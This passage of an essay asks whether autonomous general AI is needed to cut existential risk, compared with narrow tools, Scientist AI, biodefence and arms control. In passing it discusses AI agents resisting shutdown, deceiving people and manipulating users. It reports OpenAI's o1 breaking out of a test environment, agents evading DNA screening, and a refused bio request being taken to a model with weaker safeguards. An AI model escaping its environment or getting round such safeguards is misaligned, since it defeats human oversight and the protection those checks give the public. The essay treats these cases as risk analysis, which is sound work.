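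The last row is much better for AI. If general AI removed 80 per cent of a 7 per cent baseline, it could add a risk of up to about 5.7 per cent and still beat doing nothing. Whether it also beats the alternatives depends on how much risk they remove. If they removed half of the baseline and added 0.2 per cent, the limit on AI's added risk would be about 2.3 per cent, and AI would just pass with an estimated risk of 2.1 per cent. If they removed 70 per cent instead, the limit would be about 0.9 per cent and AI would fail. AI would probably fail even if they removed only half, because the 2.1 per cent estimate does not assume that anybody will build general AI, and the superforecasters' extinction estimates more than quadrupled once they assumed that AGI would arrive.

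None of these surveys asked how likely a disaster would be if nobody built general AI, which is the relevant question here. The forecasts for war and disease already include some chance that AI will arrive and make those disasters more or less likely.

The 2026 survey comes closest, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked about slow and rapid AI progress separately. In the slow case, the experts put AI risk at 2 per cent and attributed about 30 per cent of all catastrophic risk to AI, which suggests that the other dangers come to nearly 5 per cent. In the rapid case, the other dangers also come to about 5 per cent. If the experts had expected general AI to protect people from pandemics and war, the figure for rapid progress should have been clearly lower. This is only weak evidence, because the calculation mixes medians and slow progress until 2030 doesn't rule out general AI later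 in the century. But it doesn't support the idea that AI would remove 80 per cent of the baseline risk.

### Technologies nobody has invented yet

A defender of AI could object that these baselines are too low because the worst dangers may come from future technologies. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers this the strongest argument for hastening superintelligence. By Ord's estimates, nuclear war, climate change and natural hazards pose too little existential risk to justify building a dangerous AI. But synthetic biology might one day allow almost anyone to cause a catastrophe, and people might be unable to control it without AI's help.

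The estimates partly support this objection. "Other" and "unforeseen" dangers make up more than half of the risk Ord assigns to everything except AI. The superforecasters' estimates for AI, nuclear war, pandemics and natural hazards add up to less than half of the 1 per cent they gave for extinction from all causes.

Suppose that unknown technologies add 15 percentage points to the 5 per cent baseline in the example, making it 20 per cent, and that general AI would still remove 80 per cent of the total. If other means would still remove half, the limit on AI risk rises from 1.7 to about 6.4 per cent. But if other means would remove half of the known dangers and none of the unknown ones, the limit is about 14 per cent, and an AI with a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity would be the safer choice. So the objection is serious, but it depends on the alternatives being useless against the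 unknown dangers.

Some safeguards can protect against threats that nobody has foreseen. Ord notes that cleaner indoor air would slow the spread of a previously unknown virus. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that better institutional decision-making would help with unforeseen dangers more broadly.

General AI could also create some of the dangers it is meant to remove. If it sped up all of science, it would bring forward harmful inventions as well as useful ones. Ord worries about this in biology, where faster progress could create new risks and leave less time to prepare for them. Any danger that would arise only because general AI accelerated research counts toward *a*, not *R*.

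Very high baseline risks also cause a problem for the defender. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that, under a range of assumptions, pessimism about existential risk weakens the case for reducing it. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, humanity would last only about four more centuries on average after surviving this one, so there is less future to save. The defender can reply that general AI would end the danger permanently, but the AI would then have to keep removing nearly all of the risk for many centuries, including risks from inventions that nobody can yet describe. This is much harder to show than AI's ability to help design a vaccine.

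## Could narrow or non-autonomous AI tools do the same work?

An AI that helps design vaccines does not need to run a company or act without supervision. If narrow, supervised tools could provide most of general AI's protection at much less risk, general AI would fail the necessity condition. Unlike an arms control treaty, building such tools is also an alternative that an AI company could choose on its own.

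### Autonomy, generality and capability

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) sorts AI systems by three properties. Autonomy is how far a system acts without direction, generality is the range of tasks it can do, and intelligence, or capability, is how well it does them. Humans combine all three. A full AGI, in Aguirre's sense, would match or exceed the best human experts in all three. He wants governments to stop anyone from building one until people know how to do it safely.

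| System | Autonomous? | General? | Highly capable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bot that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No |
| A small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players | No | No | Yes |
| An "oracle" that only answers questions, but on any subject | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of these properties. Those with two are more useful but riskier, and he would allow them under careful management. He compares tools to chainsaws and AGI to a pet tiger, because a chainsaw can cut off your leg but, unlike a tiger, won't decide to attack you.

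People could also link several limited systems and ordinary software into a larger system that is both general and capable, with humans watching the parts and making the important decisions. If a part acted by itself, Aguirre would require its developers to state the probability that it would exceed its limits and to justify the figure. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove such things about short programs, but he admits that doing so for a large AI system is very ambitious.

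In *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of the essay, Aguirre argues that tools can give people almost everything they want from AGI. Many of the best systems for recognising speech or making scientific predictions are already narrow. He also sees no need for an artificial nuclear physicist, because plenty of human ones could use better tools. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost".

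We can roughly estimate the deaths from that delay using Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. If general AI would bring cures that prevented half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 31 million more deaths. One percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths, counting only people now alive. So tools that were two years slower but one point safer would still save more lives than general AI. Tools that were ten years slower would have to be about four points safer. This estimate leaves out future generations, whose loss would make extinction much worse, and assumes that general AI would bring the cures.

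Tools would also create risks. Somebody who wants to make a chemical weapon today has to find chemists willing to help, and a capable tool might replace those chemists. Aguirre would therefore restrict the public release of the most powerful tools. But this risk is hardly a reason to prefer general AI, which could replace the chemists too.

### Services instead of a single mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues that AI as a whole could become superintelligent without any single system being a general agent. In his model, "comprehensive AI services", each system provides a service, such as translating documents or designing aircraft parts, and one of the services is developing new services.

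Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres. The development services would interpret the request, ask about anything unclear, suggest designs, then build and test one. They would monitor the finished scheduler and upgrade it when users complained. The scheduler itself could not develop AI and would not change between upgrades.

Drexler wants to avoid an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself, becoming more capable and less predictable each time, while it pursues open-ended goals of its own. In his model, AI research still accelerates because AI services automate more and more of it. But the improvement happens across many separate systems, and people can test each product before releasing it. Self-driving cars already work somewhat like this. Engineers can pool driving data from a whole fleet, improve the software centrally and send out a new version, so individual cars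 don't have to redesign themselves.

He uses translation to show that a system can know a great deal without being dangerous. An ideal translator would know a lot of history, psychology and chemistry, but its job would still be to turn one text into another and then stop. If its developers trained it for quality and efficiency, it would have no reason to spend computing power on anything else.

In *Reframing Superintelligence: LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his model fitted the facts "quite well", although language models had turned out very differently from anything he expected. He is right that companies usually develop a model centrally and then release it as a product. However, he had also argued that AGI agents would offer no compelling value beyond what services could provide. This may be true for society as a whole, but someone who could just tell an AI to make money would surely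 find some value in that.

Drexler accepts that AI services could help criminals and make it easier to build a dangerous agent. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also raises the possibility that a system made entirely of specialised tools could behave like an agent, even if nobody intended it to. Aguirre's linked systems have the same weakness, so people would have to test the whole arrangement as well as its parts.

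### An AI that only explains

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different design called "Scientist AI". Its world model would use observations to produce competing theories of what causes what, and give each theory a probability. Its inference machine would use those theories to estimate how likely a possible answer to a question is to be true. If a doctor asked whether a drug would help a certain patient, the system might return a probability of 0.7, but it would not try to get the drug prescribed.

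Their worry is that an agent with almost any goal has reasons to avoid being switched off, to gather resources, and to deceive people who might interfere. They think dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and be able to do almost nothing except report probabilities. Several features are meant to stop goals from creeping back in:

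- It learns from a fixed set of data, so it cannot improve its training score by changing the world.
- It keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes long-term plans difficult.
- Each question has only one correct probability, given the data and the system's starting assumptions, so it has no choice of answers with which to influence people.
- Users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which prevents predictions that make themselves come true.

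Such a system could still contribute to experimental science. It would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between its theories, people would carry them out, and the results would go into the next round of data.

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that even an oracle acts on the world through its answers. An oracle that aimed to minimize its future errors would have an incentive to make the world more predictable, or to manipulate people into asking easier questions. Bengio and colleagues have a good reply, which is that a system that learns only from data already collected gains nothing by influencing the future. But this depends on training working as intended. Bengio and colleagues' firmest guarantees apply only as computing power grows without limit, and a real system would be an approximation.

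It is also fairly easy to turn Scientist AI into an agent. Somebody could ask it what to do next to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of the system to block answers that seemed too likely to cause harm, but they say this would not be enough without laws and treaties.

Scientist AI is a research plan, so nobody can yet say how much of the work of protecting humanity it could do. In the short term, its designers want to adapt existing models to check the actions of other AI systems, which is a useful but much less ambitious goal.

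### Why tools tend to become agents

People may replace AI tools with agents even if the tools work well. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern (2016), gives two reasons to expect this.

The economic reason is that humans are slow. If a person's checks take up half the time of each trading decision, a faster program can at most double the overall speed. People may also stop adding anything as AI improves. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which humans play with computer help. At first, the humans chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

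Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. A medical trial that adjusts as results come in can often finish with far fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. Similarly, an AI that decides which data to study, how long to think and what to try next should learn more than one that passively receives data. He adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

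This last argument is valid but doesn't show that agents are necessary. An army with nerve gas can do everything an army without it can, since it can leave the gas in storage, but we don't conclude that armies need nerve gas. The necessity condition allows some loss of performance in return for a large gain in safety.

In his argument about learning, Gwern also uses "agent" very broadly, counting a network's choice of which part of a picture to examine as a kind of action. That choice may make the network more accurate, but it is quite different from the network moving money or copying itself to another computer. Scientist AI would have some of the advantage he describes, because it could choose informative experiments and leave people to run them.

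His economic argument has held up better. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues accept that a superhuman AI might not need to be an agent, but expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous because human oversight is slow and costly. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that companies want agents because their customers do. It also argues that training an AI to solve harder problems makes it more persistent, whether or not its developers want this. During one test, OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, broke out of its test environment to fix a problem with the test.

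An AI company can't make a powerful general model into a tool just by calling it one. Drexler proposes narrow services, and Bengio a different training method, to try to solve this problem. Commercial pressure is a reason to doubt that people will settle for tools unless governments require them to, but it is not evidence that tools would protect people badly.

### The virtual biologist

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2024), objects more directly to tools. He thinks AI in biology should be seen as a "virtual biologist" that does everything a human biologist does, including designing and running experiments, rather than as a way of analysing data. He predicts that AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress within five to ten years.

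That would be a tenfold acceleration. Under Amdahl's law, the rule behind Gwern's trading example, this is possible only if the steps that AI cannot shorten currently take up no more than a tenth of the time. Amodei recognises the problem and lists limits on what intelligence can do, including missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, and the speed of the outside world. For example, cells take time to grow, and testing whether a vaccine protects people for a year takes at least a year.

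How much autonomy helps therefore depends on the work. In the invented figures below, tools make thinking and analysis instantaneous, and an autonomous agent also removes the time spent on human decisions, but neither can shorten the waiting.

| Project | Thinking and analysis | Human decisions | Unavoidable waiting | Speed with tools | Speed with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 45% | 15% | 40% | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
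| Software | 80% | 15% | 5% | 5 times | 20 times |

If the vaccine took 300 days without AI, it would take 165 days with tools and 120 with an agent. Those 45 days could matter a great deal during a pandemic. But the agent saves that time by removing the points at which a person might notice that the vaccine is unsafe, or that the laboratory is about to make something it shouldn't. Officials could also shorten the delays by preparing their decisions in advance.

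Amodei could fairly answer that an agent would reduce the waiting too, by designing better trials or running many experiments at once. But a tool could recommend the same trials and experiments to people. An agent would have a greater advantage if there were too few skilled people to carry them out.

So far, agents in biology seem to have a more modest role. Fortune reported in February 2026 (*Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*) that leading laboratories were using agents based on Anthropic's Claude to analyse and annotate data and to coordinate research. These tasks can delay a project by years, so the help is valuable, but the agents' role is closer to that of a very good team of assistants than to that of a biologist who runs the whole project.

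### Specialised and general systems compared

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is probably the best-known success of specialised AI. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, which helps researchers understand diseases and look for drugs. Shah and colleagues say that its intuitive understanding of proteins far exceeds any human's. AlphaFold does this without general knowledge of the world or being able to act in it.

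AlphaFold, however, had the advantage of a clear question. Biologists already wanted to predict protein shapes and could check the answers against shapes measured in the laboratory. Genewein and colleagues describe such discoveries as exploration within a space that humans have defined. Much useful research is like this, but it depends on someone defining the space first.

General models have since become very good at questions that no one built them specifically to answer. Aguirre notes that on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56 per cent and its later model o3 scored 88 per cent, while human experts averaged 70 per cent. By 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, OpenAI had used AI to produce hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs written so that a computer could check them. Building a specialised system for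 each of those problems would hardly have been practical.

Other results on their list relied much more on autonomy. AI systems translated Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. Another system found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them.

| Result | Range of knowledge | Autonomy |
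|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's protein shapes | Narrow | None: it answers one kind of question |
| Science test answers | Broad within science | None: people set questions with definite answers |
| Mathematical manuscripts | Broad within mathematics | Little: finding a proof requires no action outside the computer |
| Translating Bun | Broad within software | A lot: AI did most of the work over many days |
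| Linux security flaws | Broad within software | A lot: AI found the flaws and drafted the repairs |

These cases show how people got each result, but not that they needed to do it that way. Programmers could have translated Bun with tools that suggested one piece of code at a time, though far more slowly. A model trained only on mathematics might also have found the proofs. But the test scores and the proofs are good evidence that a system can do expert intellectual work across a field without deciding for itself what to do in the world. An oracle of the kind Aguirre would allow could have given the same answers.

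The results come from different fields, so they cannot show whether a specialised or a general system would be better at designing a vaccine. Laboratories can also use both. A general model can suggest which proteins to study, and a specialised program can then predict their shapes. Genewein and colleagues also mention groups of general models that propose new uses for existing drugs and pick the best ideas through tournaments. People can then decide which of the winning ideas to test.

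Computer security is the strongest case for autonomous AI. Attackers can use agents to search for flaws day and night, and defenders who approve every repair by hand may be too slow. But a defensive agent could still be narrow, with permission only to repair certain software. And if attackers are dangerous only because they have AI agents, the defensive agents would be removing a danger that AI helped create.

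### Who would know which tools to build?

Some defenders of AGI argue that people need general AI to know which questions to ask or which specialised systems to create. This is not very convincing for dangers we already know about. Researchers knew that protein shapes mattered without AGI, and they can already name many tools that would help against pandemics, even if it is hard to choose which to develop first.

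The argument is stronger for unforeseen dangers, which make up a large part of Ord's estimate of the baseline risk. Nobody can build a specialised tool against a threat nobody has thought of. But this is a reason to want general AI, not autonomous AI. A general oracle could look for neglected dangers and suggest tools, and people could then decide whether to build them. Drexler's development services would do something similar.

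An AI about as good as human experts would also not be much better than they are at asking the right questions, though it could ask more questions. A superintelligence might do much better. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the hallmark of superintelligence may be that it creates entirely new ways of thinking, and they quote Hassabis's test of whether an AI with only the information Einstein had could come up with general relativity. If humanity's survival depends on an idea like that, narrow tools like AlphaFold won't supply it. But Einstein worked out general relativity without controlling any laboratories, and it is far from clear that an AI would need to control them.

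### The choice that is still open

General agents are already in wide use, in laboratories as well as software companies. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that tools were probably manageable, he meant systems about as powerful as the best then available, and newer models are well beyond that. It is therefore too late to choose a world with only narrow tools, but people can still decide how much more capable and independent to make general agents.

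Autonomy comes in degrees, and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that AI agents become more dangerous as their autonomy increases, partly because actions that look safe one at a time can combine to cause harm. A company could let an agent analyse data freely but require a person's approval before it orders a virus sample or changes its own permissions. It could also use its most capable models only to answer questions, and let only weaker or narrower ones act independently. Whether anyone could enforce such limits across the industry is a separate question.

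Each step towards general AI should therefore be compared with the systems people already have. Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline risk without AI is 5 per cent. Existing AI, used well, could remove half of that risk without adding any, and a much more autonomous generation would remove 60 per cent of it. Compared with having no AI, the new generation could add a risk of up to about 3 per cent and still leave humanity safer. Compared with existing systems, it could add only about 0.5 per cent.

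## Can pandemics be made less dangerous without general AI?

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt estimated that about 30,000 people had the skills to build a virus from its published genetic sequence, using DNA from commercial suppliers. They could not yet start a new pandemic that way, because nobody had credibly identified a suitable virus. He expected someone to identify one within a decade. His plan is to make dangerous DNA harder to get, notice any outbreak early, and stop people from catching the virus, none of which requires general AI.

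### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories order custom-made DNA online. Suppliers can screen these orders by checking who the customer is and comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. If there is a match, the supplier asks questions or refuses the order. Screening does little against a government with its own facilities, but most lone attackers would depend on commercial DNA. Esvelt thinks that secure, universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold, which would leave fewer than 300 of his 30,000 people with access. This projection assumes that every supplier takes part.

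DNA suppliers in the United States don't currently have to screen orders. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a requirement tied to federal funding, which a new executive order overturned in mid-2025. The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains its terms. Laboratories that receive federal life-science funding must buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that verify customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

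Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals remain outside it. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut suppliers that do. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover more of the market. Other countries are also taking steps on screening, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may start screening just to keep their American customers.

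Some gaps are more mundane. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, quoted in a Chinese news report by 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, points out that many older benchtop machines are already in use, and that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require them to. The agency that must test the screening software is not guaranteed the funding.

The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. But in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, its staff members Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that screening gene-length sequences is no longer enough by itself, and that AI agents may defeat many current methods unless developers improve those methods. They add that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing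 benchtop machines.

### Finding an outbreak early

Sewage from aircraft and airports contains genetic material from any pathogens the passengers carry. Esvelt would sequence all of this material daily and have computers look for fragments that become exponentially more common. Every pandemic grows exponentially at some stage, so nobody needs to know in advance which pathogen to look for. The method could even detect a virus like HIV, which can spread for years before people fall ill.

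He estimated that monitoring all 328 American ports of entry would cost under a billion dollars a year, and that a basic worldwide network at busy air hubs would cost perhaps tens of millions. Early warning is valuable because, if infections double every three days, noticing an outbreak ten days sooner means facing about a tenth as many cases.

It is uncertain how many people would already have caught the virus by the time the signal stood out. More sites and deeper sequencing would help, but both cost money. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on American biosecurity, still treats a continuous monitoring system as something to be built and financed, with its governance yet to be decided.

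### Respirators and cleaner air

A powered respirator blows filtered air into a mask. Esvelt calculates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might face as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus, and that a good respirator would let in one to six of them. He would give respirators first to the roughly one-tenth of the population who provide food, water, power, policing and health care, because a society that keeps those services going can survive even a very lethal virus.

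He expected a stockpile for one person in seven to cost less than $300 per person. For a country of 340 million, the total would be about $15 billion if the $300 is per worker, or about $100 billion if it is per resident. In 2022, nobody made a respirator that was reliable, safe to take off and comfortable enough to wear all day. He thought developing one was probably a matter of ordinary engineering, but that only governments could buy enough of them.

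Respirators work only if people wear them, whereas cleaner air protects everyone in a room, including people who don't think there is a pandemic. Airliners keep their air clean with more than 20 air changes an hour, but ventilating ordinary buildings at that rate is expensive and often noisy.

Far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 200 to 230 nanometres, may be a better option. Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet damages skin and eyes, so installers point it at the ceiling. Far-UVC barely gets past the outer layer of the skin or the surface of the eye. According to *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, it can disinfect occupied rooms without acute side effects.

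By Esvelt's figures, each dose of one or two millijoules of the light per square centimetre kills about 90 per cent of germs in the air or on surfaces. One American guideline allowed 478 millijoules per square centimetre of skin a day. Over an eight-hour shift that is about one millijoule a minute, which would kill 90 per cent of the germs every minute or two. This is fast enough to protect people across a room, but too slow for two people talking face to face, who breathe each other's air within seconds. Esvelt would like much brighter lamps that switch on when somebody speaks or coughs, if further studies show them to be safe.

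The lamps are also expensive. Esvelt reported that they cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres. If an office worker takes up ten square metres, that is $1,000 to $2,000 per worker, while common infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker. The lamps would have to prevent at least half of that loss to pay for themselves, and office lamps can't prevent the colds people catch at home. Cheap LEDs would lower the cost, but in 2022 they still had to become about 50 times more efficient.

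It is also unclear how many infections far-UVC light prevents in real buildings. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, report a six-month trial in 12 Danish care homes with 635 residents. Only two of the homes had lamps, and one of those had them only in the common rooms. One bad outbreak in either home could hide any benefit. The trial was partly meant to show whether a randomised trial would be worthwhile.

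A French trial of other germicidal ultraviolet devices has a much better design. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, its published protocol, describes 848 devices in 12 nursing homes, some with hidden filters that block the light so nobody can tell which ones work. The homes swapped between working and blocked devices halfway through, and the second period was due to end in April 2026. Canadian hospitals are at an earlier stage. *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026), a press release from the infection-control coalition CHAIR, announces pilots of ceiling-level ultraviolet in Winnipeg and British Columbia. A superintelligence might design a better lamp, but people would still have to install it and count how many residents fell ill.

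### Faster vaccines

Scientists can already design an mRNA vaccine within a day of sequencing a new virus, but testing, approving, making and distributing it take far longer. The G7 countries aim to have a vaccine within 100 days. Esvelt notes that the omicron variant of covid infected about a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans within 100 days of its first sequencing. A virus released in several airports at once would spread even faster.

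An AI that cut the design work from a day to an hour would save less than 1 per cent of the 100 days. Building more factories and preparing trials in advance would save more time. AI could help much more with vaccines that scientists don't know how to make, such as one against HIV or a whole family of viruses. Governments could stockpile a family-wide vaccine before an outbreak, although Esvelt warns that a skilled attacker might engineer a virus to evade it.

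### How the defences combine

Together, these measures could stop a pandemic even if none could do so alone. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Cleaner air that prevents half of those infections brings the number down to 1.5, but the outbreak still grows. If respirators and isolation then prevent 40 per cent of the remaining infections, the number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. For a virus as contagious as measles, with about 15 new infections per case, the same measures would only reduce the number to 4.5, so they would have to work much better.

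| Defence | What it still lacks | Could advanced AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Laws covering every buyer, money for testing, software that recognises disguised or short sequences | The software, partly |
| Sequencing | Money, monitoring sites, agreements to share data | Hardly |
| Respirators | A comfortable design, factories, government orders | The design, but engineers probably can too |
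| Far-UVC | Safety studies, trials in buildings, efficient LEDs | The LEDs, perhaps |
| Vaccines | Faster testing and manufacturing, vaccines against whole virus families | Family-wide vaccines, perhaps |

Most of what is missing is money, rules and manufacturing. Governments already know roughly what to buy, and most of it would cost little for a rich country. This weakens the argument, which a defender of general AI could make, that a superintelligence would make these things cheaper or persuade governments to pay for them.

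### Do current AI models make pandemics more likely?

The best experiment so far found that AI gave novices little help with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks that resemble building a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

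With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

That result may already be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials for one task, 27 used the wrong ones, and the models had often given bad advice. Newer models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also warn against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

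Lack of knowledge no longer holds the models back. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's model scores about 61 per cent on a virology test on which experts average about 22 per cent. Earlier models did not score much lower. In a test of one kind of misuse, the versions with full safeguards refused every request, but an early version without the outer layer of safeguards refused only about 2 per cent of those requests. OpenAI fixed the problem after SecureBio reported it.

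Safeguards on one model also don't stop people from using another. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. When Claude refused one group's request, the group took it to another company's model with weaker safeguards. Experts told Gounder that the work may well have been legitimate, so the cases are not evidence of a secret weapons programme.

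The trial and its reanalysis also concern beginners, whereas Esvelt worries mostly about trained people, who need less help but might gain more from it.

### What AI adds to the defence

Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's contribution to solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat. This is plausible, but there is less direct evidence for it. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra could rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers, sometimes with better results than the originals. That could help a small public-health laboratory with no programmers. Developers are also working on screening software that can catch sequences an AI has disguised, and AI could help analysts sort through sewage data.

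None of these uses obviously needs an AI that acts without supervision, and some only repair damage that AI helped cause. For example, screening software has to improve partly because AI agents have become good at evading it.

### Counting a danger that AI helps create

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for laws to make DNA screening compulsory (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) quoted the letter's warning that the knowledge barriers around biological weapons may "meaningfully erode". So the people building advanced AI expect it could make pandemics more likely, and they asked for an ordinary law to reduce that risk.

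If general AI creates the risk of AI-assisted pandemics, protection against them doesn't count as a benefit of having developed it. A builder who cracks a gas pipe while fitting a kitchen should mend it, and he may be the best person to do so, but the repair is no reason to have hired him. Once the risk exists, though, it has to be dealt with, just as the household has to deal with the leak whoever caused it.

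Danger from models that people have already downloaded belongs in the baseline for any decision made now, because nobody can recall every copy. Danger that only the next generation of AI would create is part of the risk of building it.

Some invented figures show how much this matters:

| Situation | Pandemic risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 5 |
| Existing AI | 6 |
| Existing AI, with better biodefence | 3 |
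| More powerful AI, used by attackers only | 8 |
| More powerful AI, used by attackers and defenders | 4 |

Suppose the risk of pandemics is 8 points, and would fall to 6 without a company's new AI and to 4 with it. The AI then lowers the risk by 2 points, though the company could truthfully say that the risk halved. Better biodefence might instead lower the risk by 3 points, without adding any danger of losing control of an AI.

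The company might answer that its rivals will build the more powerful AI anyway, so the risk will be 8 whatever it does. That could be a good reason for one company to work on defences, but it can't justify the industry as a whole, because the rivals are part of the industry and each could make the same argument.

### Threats nobody has seen before

Unforeseen dangers are also the hardest for biodefence to handle. Screening software compares DNA orders with known dangers, and a vaccine has to match its virus. If AI helps somebody design an organism unlike anything in nature, people may need an equally capable AI to identify the organism and work out how to stop it.

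Much of Esvelt's plan avoids this problem. Sequencing doesn't require knowing the threat in advance, and a good filter catches particles regardless of the genes inside them.

The case for general AI is stronger for diseases that spread by other routes or attack something other than people, such as crops, which respirators can't protect. The researcher Carl Shulman guesses that, with years of warning, some rich countries could live under the strictest laboratory containment using today's technology, but only by mobilising their economies as they did in the Second World War. Protecting farms would be especially expensive, because people would have to grow food in sealed greenhouses. Such containment might prevent extinction, but most of the world could not afford it, and an attacker is unlikely to give years of warning.

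General AI might find a cheaper answer in such a case, or find one in time, but attackers could misuse the same ability. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reports a Google DeepMind researcher's warning that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". An AI that could devise a defence against any new organism could probably devise the organism too, so its owners would have to keep every attacker from using it while giving defenders the access they need.

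## Does lowering the risk of nuclear war need advanced AI, or would arms control do?

Nuclear war is a harder test for the alternatives to general AI than a pandemic is, because protection from nuclear war usually depends on cooperation between enemies, while a respirator protects its wearer no matter who released the virus. Macias expects the alternatives to fail this test, because he doubts that human governments can cooperate reliably enough to survive for long with nuclear weapons.

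### Four ways a nuclear war could start

A leader might launch a nuclear attack deliberately, either expecting to win or fearing that he would lose his weapons to an enemy strike if he waited. A smaller war, over Taiwan for example, might escalate until the losing side used a nuclear weapon. A false alarm might convince a government that missiles were on their way. Or somebody might launch a weapon without authorization.

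| How war could start | What governments can do without advanced AI | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | Limit the weapons best suited to a surprise attack | Help with checking the limits |
| Escalation | Hotlines, regular talks, settling the underlying dispute | Advice to leaders |
| False alarm | Announce missile tests, take missiles off alert | Better analysis of warning data |
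| Unauthorised launch | Locks, storing warheads away from missiles | Spotting intruders and faults |

The risk of deliberate attack depends on the kind of weapons each side has as well as the number. The American Peacekeeper missile carried ten warheads. With such missiles, an attacker could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos for each one it fired, so both sides would have a reason to shoot first. If every missile carried a single warhead, an attacker would use up at least one missile for each one it destroyed. A 1993 treaty, START II, would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but it never took effect.

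Arms control does least to prevent escalation. Limits on missiles did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and a hotline helps only if the leaders want to talk. The case for AI is strongest for escalation because better judgement would help most there.

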